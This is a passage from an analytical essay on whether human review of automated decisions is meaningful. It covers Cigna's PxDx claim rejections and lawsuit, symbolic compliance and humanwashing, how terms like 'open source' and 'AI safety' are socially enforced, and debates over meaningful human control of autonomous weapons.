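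Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna rejected his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency as unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test had confirmed the deficiency.

Cigna (2023) replied in a press release that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and applies after patients have had their treatment, and that 94% of the claims go through automatically while medical directors review the rest. It says that most patients owe nothing after a rejection because doctors in its network should not bill them, and that any savings go to the employers and other clients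 who pay for the plans. It also says that the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

Some of this is fair, since nobody went without treatment because of PxDx, and matching codes is a sensible way to pay an uncontroversial bill. But the 94% are claims that no doctor needed to see, so the figure is no evidence of what the doctors did with the other 6%. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little, because the rule is about who makes the medical decision.

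Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx to reject the claims. The judge disagreed in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that, even on the standard most favourable to Cigna, the company could not read this as allowing an algorithm to decide so long as a medical director "pushes the button". He also considered a California statute that allows only a competent, licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

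The judge had to assume for this purpose that the patients' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that the doctors behaved as ProPublica reported. He dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the other claims of three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never processed their bills.

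Cigna (2025) then filed a formal answer denying that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

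The case suggests that Edelman's first premise is not essential. The phrase "by a medical director" is very clear for legal language, yet a company can apparently still respond to it with an empty procedure. However, people inside Cigna saw some ambiguity. A former official who helped design the system recalled thinking that it might fall into a legal grey zone, and said the company's lawyers approved it.

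### Do courts and regulators accept the signature?

Edelman's theory predicts that officials will come to accept the doctor's signature as proof that a doctor decided. So far, in disputes over automated decisions, officials have tended to examine what the human reviewer actually did. The California judge did this, the Amsterdam court wanted proof of what Uber's reviewers had done, and the ICO treated rejections that managers had barely looked at as automated. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. New York City's department comes closest to a counterexample, since it found far fewer problems than the state's auditors did at the same companies. Its leniency may have been due more to a staff shortage than to respect for the companies' paperwork.

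These cases are few and unusual. The reporters had an internal Cigna spreadsheet that listed how many claims each doctor had handled, and without it the patients could have pointed to little more than a signed letter. The ICO had employers willing to talk. A court that sees only a policy and a training record has much less reason to be suspicious. Deference in employment law also grew over three decades, so a few sceptical rulings in the early years of AI regulation are compatible with Edelman's theory.

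EU law makes some deference compulsory by presuming that products conform if they follow a cited technical standard. This resembles Edelman's fourth premise, except that the Commission checks the standard beforehand and an authority can rebut the presumption. It could still lead to symbolic compliance. If the oversight standard required only a description of the override button, a provider could qualify for the presumption even if nobody used the button.

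Edelman's last premise, that the law comes to mean what companies do, is the hardest to test because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun to apply. The draft of EN 18286 gives some cause for concern, because it largely let providers decide in their own plans what counts as effective. In Britain, Parliament took the word "meaningful" from data protection regulators rather than from companies.

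### Moral crumple zones and humanwashing

When something goes wrong, the person who signed off is an obvious target for blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

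In March 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was some basis for blaming the driver, who had been looking away from the road and could have braked. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention during hours of uneventful driving, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

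In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a "human in the loop" without disclosing how little that person may do. They think the law encourages this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that are "solely" automated. Wilson and colleagues go too far when they suggest that people lose all protection under the GDPR once a human takes part, because most of the regulation still applies.

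Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together made worse decisions on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues suspect humanwashing wherever the human has no evident effect, which is a little unfair to a company that hasn't measured the effect.

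One nominal reviewer can be part of all these problems. If the allegations against Cigna are true, the plans' assurance that a medical director would decide was humanwashing, and the signatures were symbolic compliance with California's statute. The doctors may also have served as a moral crumple zone, since ProPublica published the names and totals of three of them, although the patients sued the company. The problems can also occur separately. An airline pilot with excellent training can take the blame for an autopilot failure even if no one misrepresented anything, and a company can use a brochure to humanwash a product that no law regulates.

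### The case for open-ended duties

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan took a much more hopeful view of vague laws in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. American law then gave most companies few detailed rules on personal data, but the Federal Trade Commission could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice. Privacy officers said this uncertainty gave them influence. Because nobody could be sure what the Commission would object to next, an officer could tell the board that following the existing rules was not enough and that the company should consider what its customers would expect. In France and Spain, where companies focused more on the formalities regulators required, privacy staff generally had less say in business decisions.

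This is a strong objection to Edelman, because in it the same ambiguity leads to better practice than the letter of the law requires. The interviews with AI ethics staff partly support it, since the prospect of regulation was one of the few arguments that got products changed. Staff also had to be inventive. At one social media company, they had no demographic data to compare groups of users, so they devised a measure of how much individual users' experiences differed overall and tried to reduce it, hoping that differences between groups would shrink too.

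An invented example shows why that hope needs checking. Suppose half the members of group A get 80 views per post and half get 20, while in group B the figures are 70 and 10. The company then evens out views within each group, so everyone in A gets 50 and everyone in B gets 40. The range between individuals has fallen from 70 views to 10, but group B is still 10 views behind on average, as before. Bamberger and Mulligan could point to the measure as the kind of initiative that comes from giving insiders room to think. Edelman could reply that the company now has an impressive chart to show a regulator, even though the gap between the groups hasn't changed.

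Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers known as leaders in their field, who probably had more influence than most and may have overestimated it. Waldman later interviewed engineers and designers and found that the officers' broad idea of privacy seldom reached them. Both findings could be true, since a vague law may well get a privacy officer a hearing with the board without changing what the engineers build.

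Settling the matter requires measuring results, not just conducting more interviews. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly did this for employment, using up to three decades of federal workforce data from 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people responsible for the goal had a clear effect. Both are visible structures of the kind Edelman described, so any such structure should be judged by whether it changes outcomes.

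To study human oversight, researchers could give planted errors to reviewers at a few hundred employers before and after each employer appoints someone to run oversight. If Edelman is right, documentation should grow while reviewers catch about the same share of errors. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, reviewers should catch more, particularly where the new appointee can delay a system's launch. To find out whether vague duties work better than precise ones, researchers would also need to compare employers under each kind of law. They could use company records to count how often objections from ethics staff led to product changes.

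Researchers could also use the AI Act's start date to make a comparison. Article 14 will mostly not apply to hiring tools already on the market by 2 December 2027, so they could test reviewers who use tools released before and after that date and compare the results. They would have to account for ordinary software improvements and for providers that rushed a weak product to market to avoid the duty. For the courts, they could repeat the study of the 1,024 opinions, this time using rulings about AI, and record whether each judge asked what the reviewers had actually done.

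## Social enforcement: how a new definition comes to be followed

Few disputes over a reviewer's work ever reach a judge, but a company may still keep to a strict definition because its peers, customers, critics or the press would object if it didn't. This pressure is called social enforcement, and it carries no legal penalty. Drivers leaving Uber for a rival because they thought its reviews were a sham would have been social enforcement, whereas the Dutch regulator's fine against the company was legal enforcement.

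A word can be popular without anyone enforcing a definition of it. Many companies say they practise "responsible AI", and people rarely complain when a company uses the phrase loosely, because few could say what it rules out. People can also agree on a definition and then ignore it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes the concept people believe they are applying from the one that actually guides them. It argues that many AI safety researchers would agree that their field covers harms from AI in general, yet treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it. There was the same gap when the British hiring manager, who had learned to review every score, gave the candidates marked red only a glance.

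One can tell whether a definition is socially enforced by looking at what happens to someone who breaks it and whether others hold back because they expect the same treatment.

### What three accounts predict

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says that a rule is a social norm if enough people know it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must believe enough others think they should follow it too. Some people also need to believe that others might punish a breach, through gossip, open criticism or exclusion. How many is "enough" differs from person to person.

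If Bicchieri is right, publicizing noncompliance can discourage compliance. The news that few New York employers had posted a bias audit might shame some of the others into posting one, but it also suggests to them that hardly anyone complies. People may also avoid the situations in which a norm applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's description of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. An employer does something similar when it describes its software as "decision support" to escape the rules on automated decisions.

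*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how norms spread between states in a life cycle with three stages. First, promoters try to persuade governments, as the campaign for meaningful human control of weapons is doing. If they persuade enough of them, a cascade follows, in which other governments join largely for the sake of their reputation. Finally, officials and professionals internalise the norm and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade seldom began before about a third of states had adopted the norm. They also thought some states mattered more than others, since a ban on a weapon achieves little without the countries that make it.

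This account predicts that a norm spreads slowly at first, then quickly, until people no longer discuss it. It also suggests that a fully internalised norm could survive people learning that some others break it, whereas Bicchieri would expect the norm to weaken as soon as people stopped believing that others complied.

A third group of writers, who work on improving concepts as well as analysing them ("conceptual engineering"), asks whether anyone can bring about such a change on purpose. Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) did much to define the field, doubts it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises his view as being that we have little or no control over the process, which would mean that a definition catches on mostly by luck.

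Christian Nimtz is more hopeful and proposes using social norms, as Bicchieri understands them, to get a new definition adopted. A reformer would start with a small group whose judgement others respect and persuade its members to adopt the new meaning. Everyone else could then follow because they trust that group, even without examining the reasons themselves.

Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, point out that some institutions already control which concepts people use. The World Health Organization revises its classification of diseases, and doctors, insurers and regulators adopt the changes. Lawyers learn the current legal meanings in training and have to use them in court. On this view, a new definition spreads most reliably where an institution controls training and admission to a profession, but no institution controls who may supervise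 a hiring tool.

*Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* argues that people can also have good reasons of their own to impede a new concept. For example, an employer that saves money because "review" is interpreted loosely may understand the stricter meaning and still oppose it.

### Overturning a convention with a quarter of the group

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a determined minority can change what everyone else does. The researchers paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. In each round, the software paired the players and showed each pair a photograph of a face, which both players then named. They earned money if the names matched and lost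 some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then sent in confederates, who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. The share of confederates varied by group. Minorities of about 25% or more won over most of the other players, while smaller ones failed. This threshold is much lower than the 51% that classical stability analysis in economics suggests, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

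A rough model shows why two extra confederates can matter so much. It assumes that each ordinary player in a group of 20 uses whichever name came up more often in their last 12 pairings, and keeps the old name if there is a tie. With three confederates, a given player has about a 0.09% chance of having heard the new name at least seven times out of 12. With five, the chance is about 1.9%. The chance that at least one ordinary player is ready to switch at any given moment therefore rises from about one in 60 to one in four, and each player who switches makes the next switch more likely.

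The 25% threshold can vary with the setting, as Centola and colleagues expected. In this model, for example, players with longer memories would be harder to convert. The researchers also assigned players to a fully connected network, in which anyone could meet anyone. But a hospital's managers mostly deal with other hospitals, so a new definition could dominate among hospitals and never reach recruiters.

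A larger difference is that the players had no reason to prefer one name to another. Bicchieri calls this a coordination game, since all that matters is doing what others do. Regulation usually involves what she calls a mixed-motive game, in which people could gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. For example, two employers might each choose between paying recruiters to read applications properly and letting them skim. With the payoffs from her example, each gets 3 if both read and 1 if both skim. If only one skims, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Skimming is worth one more than reading whatever the other does, so a minority of employers that read carefully would just lose money.

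Bicchieri argues that a social norm can turn such a game into a coordination game. Someone who has accepted the norm most wants everyone to read, and would skim only if the others did. A committed minority might then get the others to read, much as in the experiment. But the players in the experiment already want to coordinate, and for employers the hard part is getting to that point.

Players in the naming game also could not pretend to adopt a new name, because typing it was adopting it, and their partner saw it at once. An employer, however, can write "meaningful human review" into every policy without changing how anyone reads an application. Even if a quarter of employers used the phrase sincerely and the rest copied it within a month, applicants might notice no difference.

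### Five conditions for social enforcement

An employer that has not accepted a norm will compare what it saves by breaking it with what it expects to lose. The expected loss is roughly the chance that an outsider sees the breach, times the chance that they recognise it as one, times the chance that they say so, times how much the employer loses when they do.

The employer with 2,000 applications needs 100 hours to read them all, so at £25 an hour, skimming saves it nearly £2,500. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of finding out, a 50% chance of recognising the breach and a 50% chance of complaining, and that a complaint would cost the employer £100,000 in lost business. The expected loss is £250, much less than the saving. If the employer had to publish how many applications its recruiters opened, and this raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected loss would be £12,500. The figures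 are invented, but because the factors are multiplied, one very small factor can keep the expected loss low even when the others are large.

Four conditions follow from this sum, and a fifth from the fact that the accused can dispute the definition:

- outsiders can see breaches;
- a stranger can judge whether something is a breach;
- someone gains by pointing it out;
- the accused loses something;
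- the term resists stretching, so that the accused cannot escape by changing what it means.

The history of "open source" provides a good test because the same term has worked well in one field and badly in the next.

### How programmers police "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit, published the Open Source Definition in 1998. It adapted the text from guidelines that Bruce Perens and other volunteers had written for Debian, a free operating system. The definition has ten criteria for software licences. Anyone must be able to obtain the source code, change it and pass it on, and the licence may not discriminate against any group of people or any field of use. OSI also keeps a list of licences it has approved.

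OSI does not own the words. An attempt to register "open source" as an American trademark failed in 1999 because the phrase was too descriptive, so for most purposes a company that misuses it has only critics to fear. (There are exceptions. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that a company had falsely advertised a database as free and open source.)

The critics have been effective. In 2018 the database company MongoDB adopted a new licence that placed heavy conditions on anyone who sold its software as an online service. It asked OSI to approve the licence, met strong opposition and withdrew the request in 2019. Debian and Red Hat, which distribute collections of open-source software, stopped including MongoDB's database. When HashiCorp put similar limits on its tool Terraform in 2023, competitors and users launched a rival version based on the last open-source code. HashiCorp itself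 described the new licence as "source-available".

HashiCorp's choice of words is better evidence of enforcement than any of the protests. The company wanted to restrict its competitors and was willing to anger its users, but it still stopped calling its software open source instead of stretching the term. It is harder to show that social pressure changes licences. The search company Elastic dropped its open-source licence in 2021 and added an OSI-approved one in 2024, but its founder explained that the original dispute with Amazon had largely been resolved.

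All five conditions hold reasonably well here. Licences are public, and a programmer can compare one with the ten criteria or look it up on OSI's list. Rivals gain customers by exposing a false claim. The accused may lose volunteer contributors, a place in Debian and customers whose lawyers accept only approved licences. The criteria have hardly changed since the early years, which makes them hard to stretch. Nimtz's proposal also fits, since most users of the term have never read the criteria and rely on people who have.

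The LessWrong post *Avoiding Jargon Confusion* expresses doubt that anyone can stop the misuse of a term by punishing it. Programmers seem to have succeeded with "open source" for about 25 years, though it took a lot of arguing, partly because newcomers naturally take the term to mean that they can see the source code. One commenter on the post recommends names that convey their own definition, and a more accurate name might have needed less policing.

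### The dispute over open-source AI

A programmer changes a program by editing its source code, but an AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and on the training code and data. It isn't obvious which of these a developer must release before the model is "open", a question that didn't arise when the 1998 criteria were written.

Meta called its model Llama 2 open source when it released the weights in July 2023. The licence prohibited various uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. These terms plainly broke the old criteria, and OSI objected within days, but Meta went on calling its Llama models open source. OSI's objection did Meta little harm because developers wanted a capable free model whatever its label, and no equivalent of Debian could remove it from their computers.

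OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the code, and let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They do not have to publish the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. In OSI's trials, models such as Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not. Mixtral failed even though it has an OSI-approved licence, so checking the licence alone is not enough to tell whether a model meets the definition.

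Meta objected to the new definition, saying that no single definition of open-source AI existed. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thought it too weak because it did not require the release of training data, and said that it eroded the meaning of "open source". The programmers who had enforced the old definition together were now divided, which made it harder for any of them to speak for the community.

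The requirement about data also fails the second condition. An outsider can read a licence in ten minutes, but checking whether a description of the data is good enough to rebuild the system might require a training run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a well-known approved licence, but not the training data. The company and much of the press called it open source, and few readers could have judged whether it met OSI's test.

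The AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, which gives companies a new reason to want the open-source label. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences bar commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users, but they do not require developers to release training data. Officials thus adopted much of the older part of the definition, which programmers had enforced for decades, and left out the training-data requirement, on which programmers disagreed.

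Companies that share only their models' weights now have an accurate term for what they do, "open-weight", which has reduced the pressure to misuse "open source", although "open source" still sounds better. OpenAI used "open-weight" for the models it released in August 2025, and that description is easy to check. *Avoiding Jargon Confusion* recommends supplying a separate term in this way. Its example is "affordance", which the design writer Don Norman had used for an action that an object makes possible. Designers began to use it for the visible marks that show people where to press, because they had no other word for them. Correcting them did not help, and Norman eventually offered them the word "signifier".

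### How "safety" widened

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in two directions. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm, such as "bullying", gradually cover more. The creep is horizontal when a word comes to cover new kinds of harm and vertical when it comes to cover milder ones.

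They start from safety engineering, where a safe system is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that writers on AI have extended the word "safety" horizontally, to cover injustices such as biased hiring and the risk that AI destroys humanity. The vertical extension covers milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as the distress of someone who has become dependent on a chatbot. After the international AI summit in Britain in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

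The evidence that "safety" has different meanings is stronger than the evidence that its meaning changed. Fearnley and Habli compare a definition from one field with statements from another, and acknowledge that this change of context explains part of the shift. Many of the people who worried about human extinction never used the engineers' definition, so two communities may have been using the same word with different meanings. The practical result is still much the same, because a company that calls its model safe can choose which meaning to defend.

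Fearnley and Habli don't see the widening of "AI safety" as a loss overall, because it encourages developers to consider more kinds of harm and may lead them to state exactly which harms they mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and recommend the broad meaning, under which AI safety is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They want people to judge each effort on its merits, and see no good reason to exclude privacy or bias.

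A broad definition of "safe" makes a poor basis for accusations, though it may well be the best way to define a field of research. If the word covers everything from insults to extinction, a company can answer a complaint about one harm by pointing to its progress on another. This is one form of safety washing, or making a product or company look safer than it is. Fearnley and Habli cite a narrower meaning from Ren and colleagues, who use the term for presenting gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test and the old one scored 70. If models with the new one's general ability usually score 80, the company has made no special progress on safety, but it can still truthfully report a ten-point gain.

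Critics can also misuse the charge of "safety washing" by applying it to any approach they dislike, because there is no agreed measure of how safe an advanced model is, as there is for a factory's carbon emissions. Narrower terms would help both companies and critics. If a company says "we tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons", others can investigate that claim. Public scorecards of AI companies depend on claims of this sort.

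The table applies the five conditions to the cases so far and to a human review of rejected job applications. The entries are judgements, and three of the four columns describe ongoing disputes.

| Condition | Open-source software | Open-source AI | "Safe" AI | Meaningful review of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see breaches | Yes, in the licence | In the licence, but not always in the data | Seldom | No, unless the employer publishes records |
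| A stranger can judge | Usually | For the licence only | Not without a narrower claim | Only in extreme cases |
| Someone gains by objecting | Rivals and distributors | Developers of fully open models | Rivals and campaigners | Rejected applicants, who rarely know |
| The accused loses | Contributors, distribution and customers | Little so far | Some reputation | Little |
| The term resists stretching | Yes | Partly | No | No |

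The pattern fits the five conditions, but open-source software is such an obvious example that the conditions may have been drawn up with it in mind, so its success does little to confirm them. A term that met all five and still failed would be more informative.

The conditions for social enforcement favour publishing figures on human review, such as the share of rejected job applications that a person opened or the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, because outsiders could use them to compare employers.

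### Sharing a word without sharing its meaning

Groups can work together for years using a term they understand differently. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, explain this with the sociological idea of a boundary object. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989 to describe things that several communities share, which are stable enough for all of them to recognise and flexible enough for each to use in its own way. For example, an engineer sees a hiring tool as something to build, a lawyer as something to assess and an employer as something to manage.

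People can also agree on the term "human oversight" while understanding it differently. An engineer may take it to mean a stop button, a lawyer a duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and a personnel manager the cost of two more staff. All three can sign a contract that promises effective oversight and discover that they disagree only when a case falls outside the meaning they share, such as when an overseer had a stop button but no time to look at the screen. Until then, the term may spread quickly because using it commits nobody to much.

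Deckenbrunnen and colleagues study how such groups arrive at a more definite meaning in regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops a system under an authority's supervision. The AI Act requires member states to set up these sandboxes. The company proposes a design and a way to test it, the authority responds, and they repeat this until they have a provisional answer to what counts as, for example, sufficient oversight. They then write an exit report that others can learn from.

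The documents and tools that the groups use while working out a meaning are called "boundary negotiating artifacts". One proposed tool has each party write its requirements and tests into a shared file that software can read, so everyone can see who asked for what. When the changes between versions become very small, the meaning has probably settled, although the company's engineers may also have lost patience and stopped asking for changes.

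Deckenbrunnen and colleagues defend some legal uncertainty, arguing that if officials fixed the meaning of oversight too early, nobody would have room to discover what works. They mention a workshop on human oversight, run by Ooms and colleagues, whose participants found the vague requirements a problem but valued the freedom to bring in different perspectives. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and on two technical proposals, one by some of the same researchers, and the paper reports no trial of either.

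The agreed meaning also depends on who takes part. A start-up and a friendly official could settle on one that suits them both without considering the applicants the tool will reject. If the exit report states the meaning precisely and is made public, outsiders can at least criticise it and compare other companies' practices with it. A report that says only that the parties achieved "effective oversight" would leave the term as vague as before.

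### When social pressure protects a bad definition

A definition can meet all five conditions without being a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that many norms persist even though they are inefficient or widely unpopular. People can keep following the norms that sustain corruption even when corruption brings their society close to collapse. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but there is no comparably simple way to change a norm on purpose.

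Bicchieri describes how a norm can survive even if most people dislike it. Each person sees the others comply, assumes they approve, and keeps quiet. Suppose the recruiters in an industry all treat a glance at the software's ranking as a proper review. Many may privately think this a disgrace, but anyone who spent three minutes on each file would look slow and have no reason to think her colleagues agreed with her. An anonymous survey might change more behaviour than a new guideline, because it would show the recruiters what the others think.

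The Open Source Definition has a similar problem. It forbids licences that discriminate against fields of use, so a programmer cannot ban the use of her code for torture or mass surveillance and still call it open source. In 2019 the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which prohibits uses that violate human rights, and OSI said it did not qualify. Some AI developers have met the same obstacle with licences that prohibit harmful uses of their models. Defenders of the rule reply that if every author could add her own prohibitions, nobody could safely combine code from a thousand authors. Both sides have a point, but Ehmke's side had to argue against twenty years of settled usage. Resistance to stretching the definition had kept companies from misusing the term, but it also made the rule hard to reconsider.

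Queloz and Bieber see a wider danger in making new concepts easy to impose, because whoever can decide what people mean by "legitimate" can make their own power look legitimate. They cite the diarist Victor Klemperer's account of how Nazi newspapers, broadcasts and school books narrowed "heroism" to military daring without anyone having to decree a definition. They conclude that, for most of public life, it is good that words are hard to redefine.

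They make an exception for fields that need a common vocabulary, such as medicine and law, and suggest that those who control it keep to one domain, be open about what they are changing, and be accountable to the people affected. Those who set a technical definition of human oversight in hiring could meet the first two conditions fairly easily. The third is harder because job applicants cannot vote out a standards committee or a group of influential programmers.

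Some drift is also useful, and a community that punishes every departure from a definition can end up keeping a less useful concept. A commenter on *Avoiding Jargon Confusion* gives the example of "infohazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to include true information that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Many people now use it only for information that harms whoever learns it, which the commenter finds more helpful.

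A review is supposed to catch mistakes, but peers who check only whether it took place can keep a useless one going for years. Those who draft a definition of meaningful review could allow for this by setting a date to reconsider it and saying what evidence would count against it. If reviewers who meet the definition catch no more planted errors than those who don't, the definition should change, even if people follow it faithfully. Programmers never needed such a test for "open source", because a licence either grants a freedom or doesn't.

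## Meaningful human control of weapons

"Meaningful human control" of weapons refers to the role people should keep in the use of force. The British group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. No treaty requires such control, so campaigners have had to promote it through persuasion and public criticism.

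Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to an ambiguity in British policy. A defence minister had promised that weapons would "always be under human control", but a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as legal if the aircraft's system could assess the target properly. The two positions are compatible if "control" includes setting a weapon's mission, which a person always does. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out that interpretation.

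The group wanted meaningful control over each individual attack, which required at least:

- information: the operator and planners know what is in the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, and what the weapon will do there;
- action: a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack;
- accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

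One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon carried out further attacks that each needed fresh consideration. Article 36 (2015) later added that control had to be more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

The phrase spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* quotes Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, telling the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* asked governments what would count as such control. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. At a CCW meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion.

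UNIDIR thought the phrase appealed to people because it took no technical knowledge to understand and named an aim most governments might share. It noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made the phrase much easier to accept. A government can claim control over a weapon system because engineers designed and tested it well, but control over an individual attack suggests that somebody considered that attack. UNIDIR did not think the phrase needed a precise definition, since the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

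### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had adopted its own wording a few months before Article 36 published its paper. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one system. In the US interpretation, judgement covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

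The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still current in spring 2026. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days. The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent, though Congress must now be notified.

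The American wording and Article 36's would apply differently to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar and dives into it. UNIDIR lists it among the few deployed weapons that move about and attack without a human approving the specific target.

A commander who sends a Harpy to patrol fifty kilometres of coast for two hours does not know which radar it will attack, when, or who will be standing nearby. By Article 36's criteria, she lacks information about the attack, and it is doubtful that launching the aircraft counts as starting the attack. The same mission could satisfy the directive if tests show that the Harpy keeps to the area and time she sets, and senior officials have approved the weapon. She would then exercise her judgement by deciding to use it on that coast.

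The two would probably agree if she launched the Harpy at a known radar on an uninhabited island ten minutes away. They disagree about how far and for how long a weapon may operate after the last human decision. But Article 36 did not always insist on the difference. One of its briefings, quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, listed "appropriate" human judgement among terms for "the same or similar concepts". Treating the terms as similar made it easier to find allies, but it also allowed the United States to reply that it already had such a policy.

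### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. For them, a "system" includes the people and institutions around a machine, and it is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

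- tracking: its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to them;
- tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires anybody to press a button at the moment of attack. The commander who launches the Harpy wants to destroy air defences but has a strong reason not to kill hospital patients. If the enemy moves a radar onto a hospital roof, that reason counts against the attack, but the Harpy detects only the radar signal and dives anyway, so tracking fails. On the uninhabited island, no hospital can appear within ten minutes, so the munition and the limits the commander set together respond to her reasons well enough for tracking. Tracing depends on what she knows. If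 she understands that the Harpy cannot recognise a hospital, the attack can be traced to her. If a contractor loaded the list of radar signals and she does not know what is on it, she may not understand the weapon well enough for tracing.

Suppose an officer approves targets that software suggests. She takes a positive action each time, so Article 36's second requirement is met. The system tracks her reasons only if she would have noticed and refused had a suggested barracks in fact been a school. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, the strikes depend on the software's score and not on anything she cares about. A Harpy that nobody is watching can therefore be under more meaningful control than a targeting system in which an officer approves every target.

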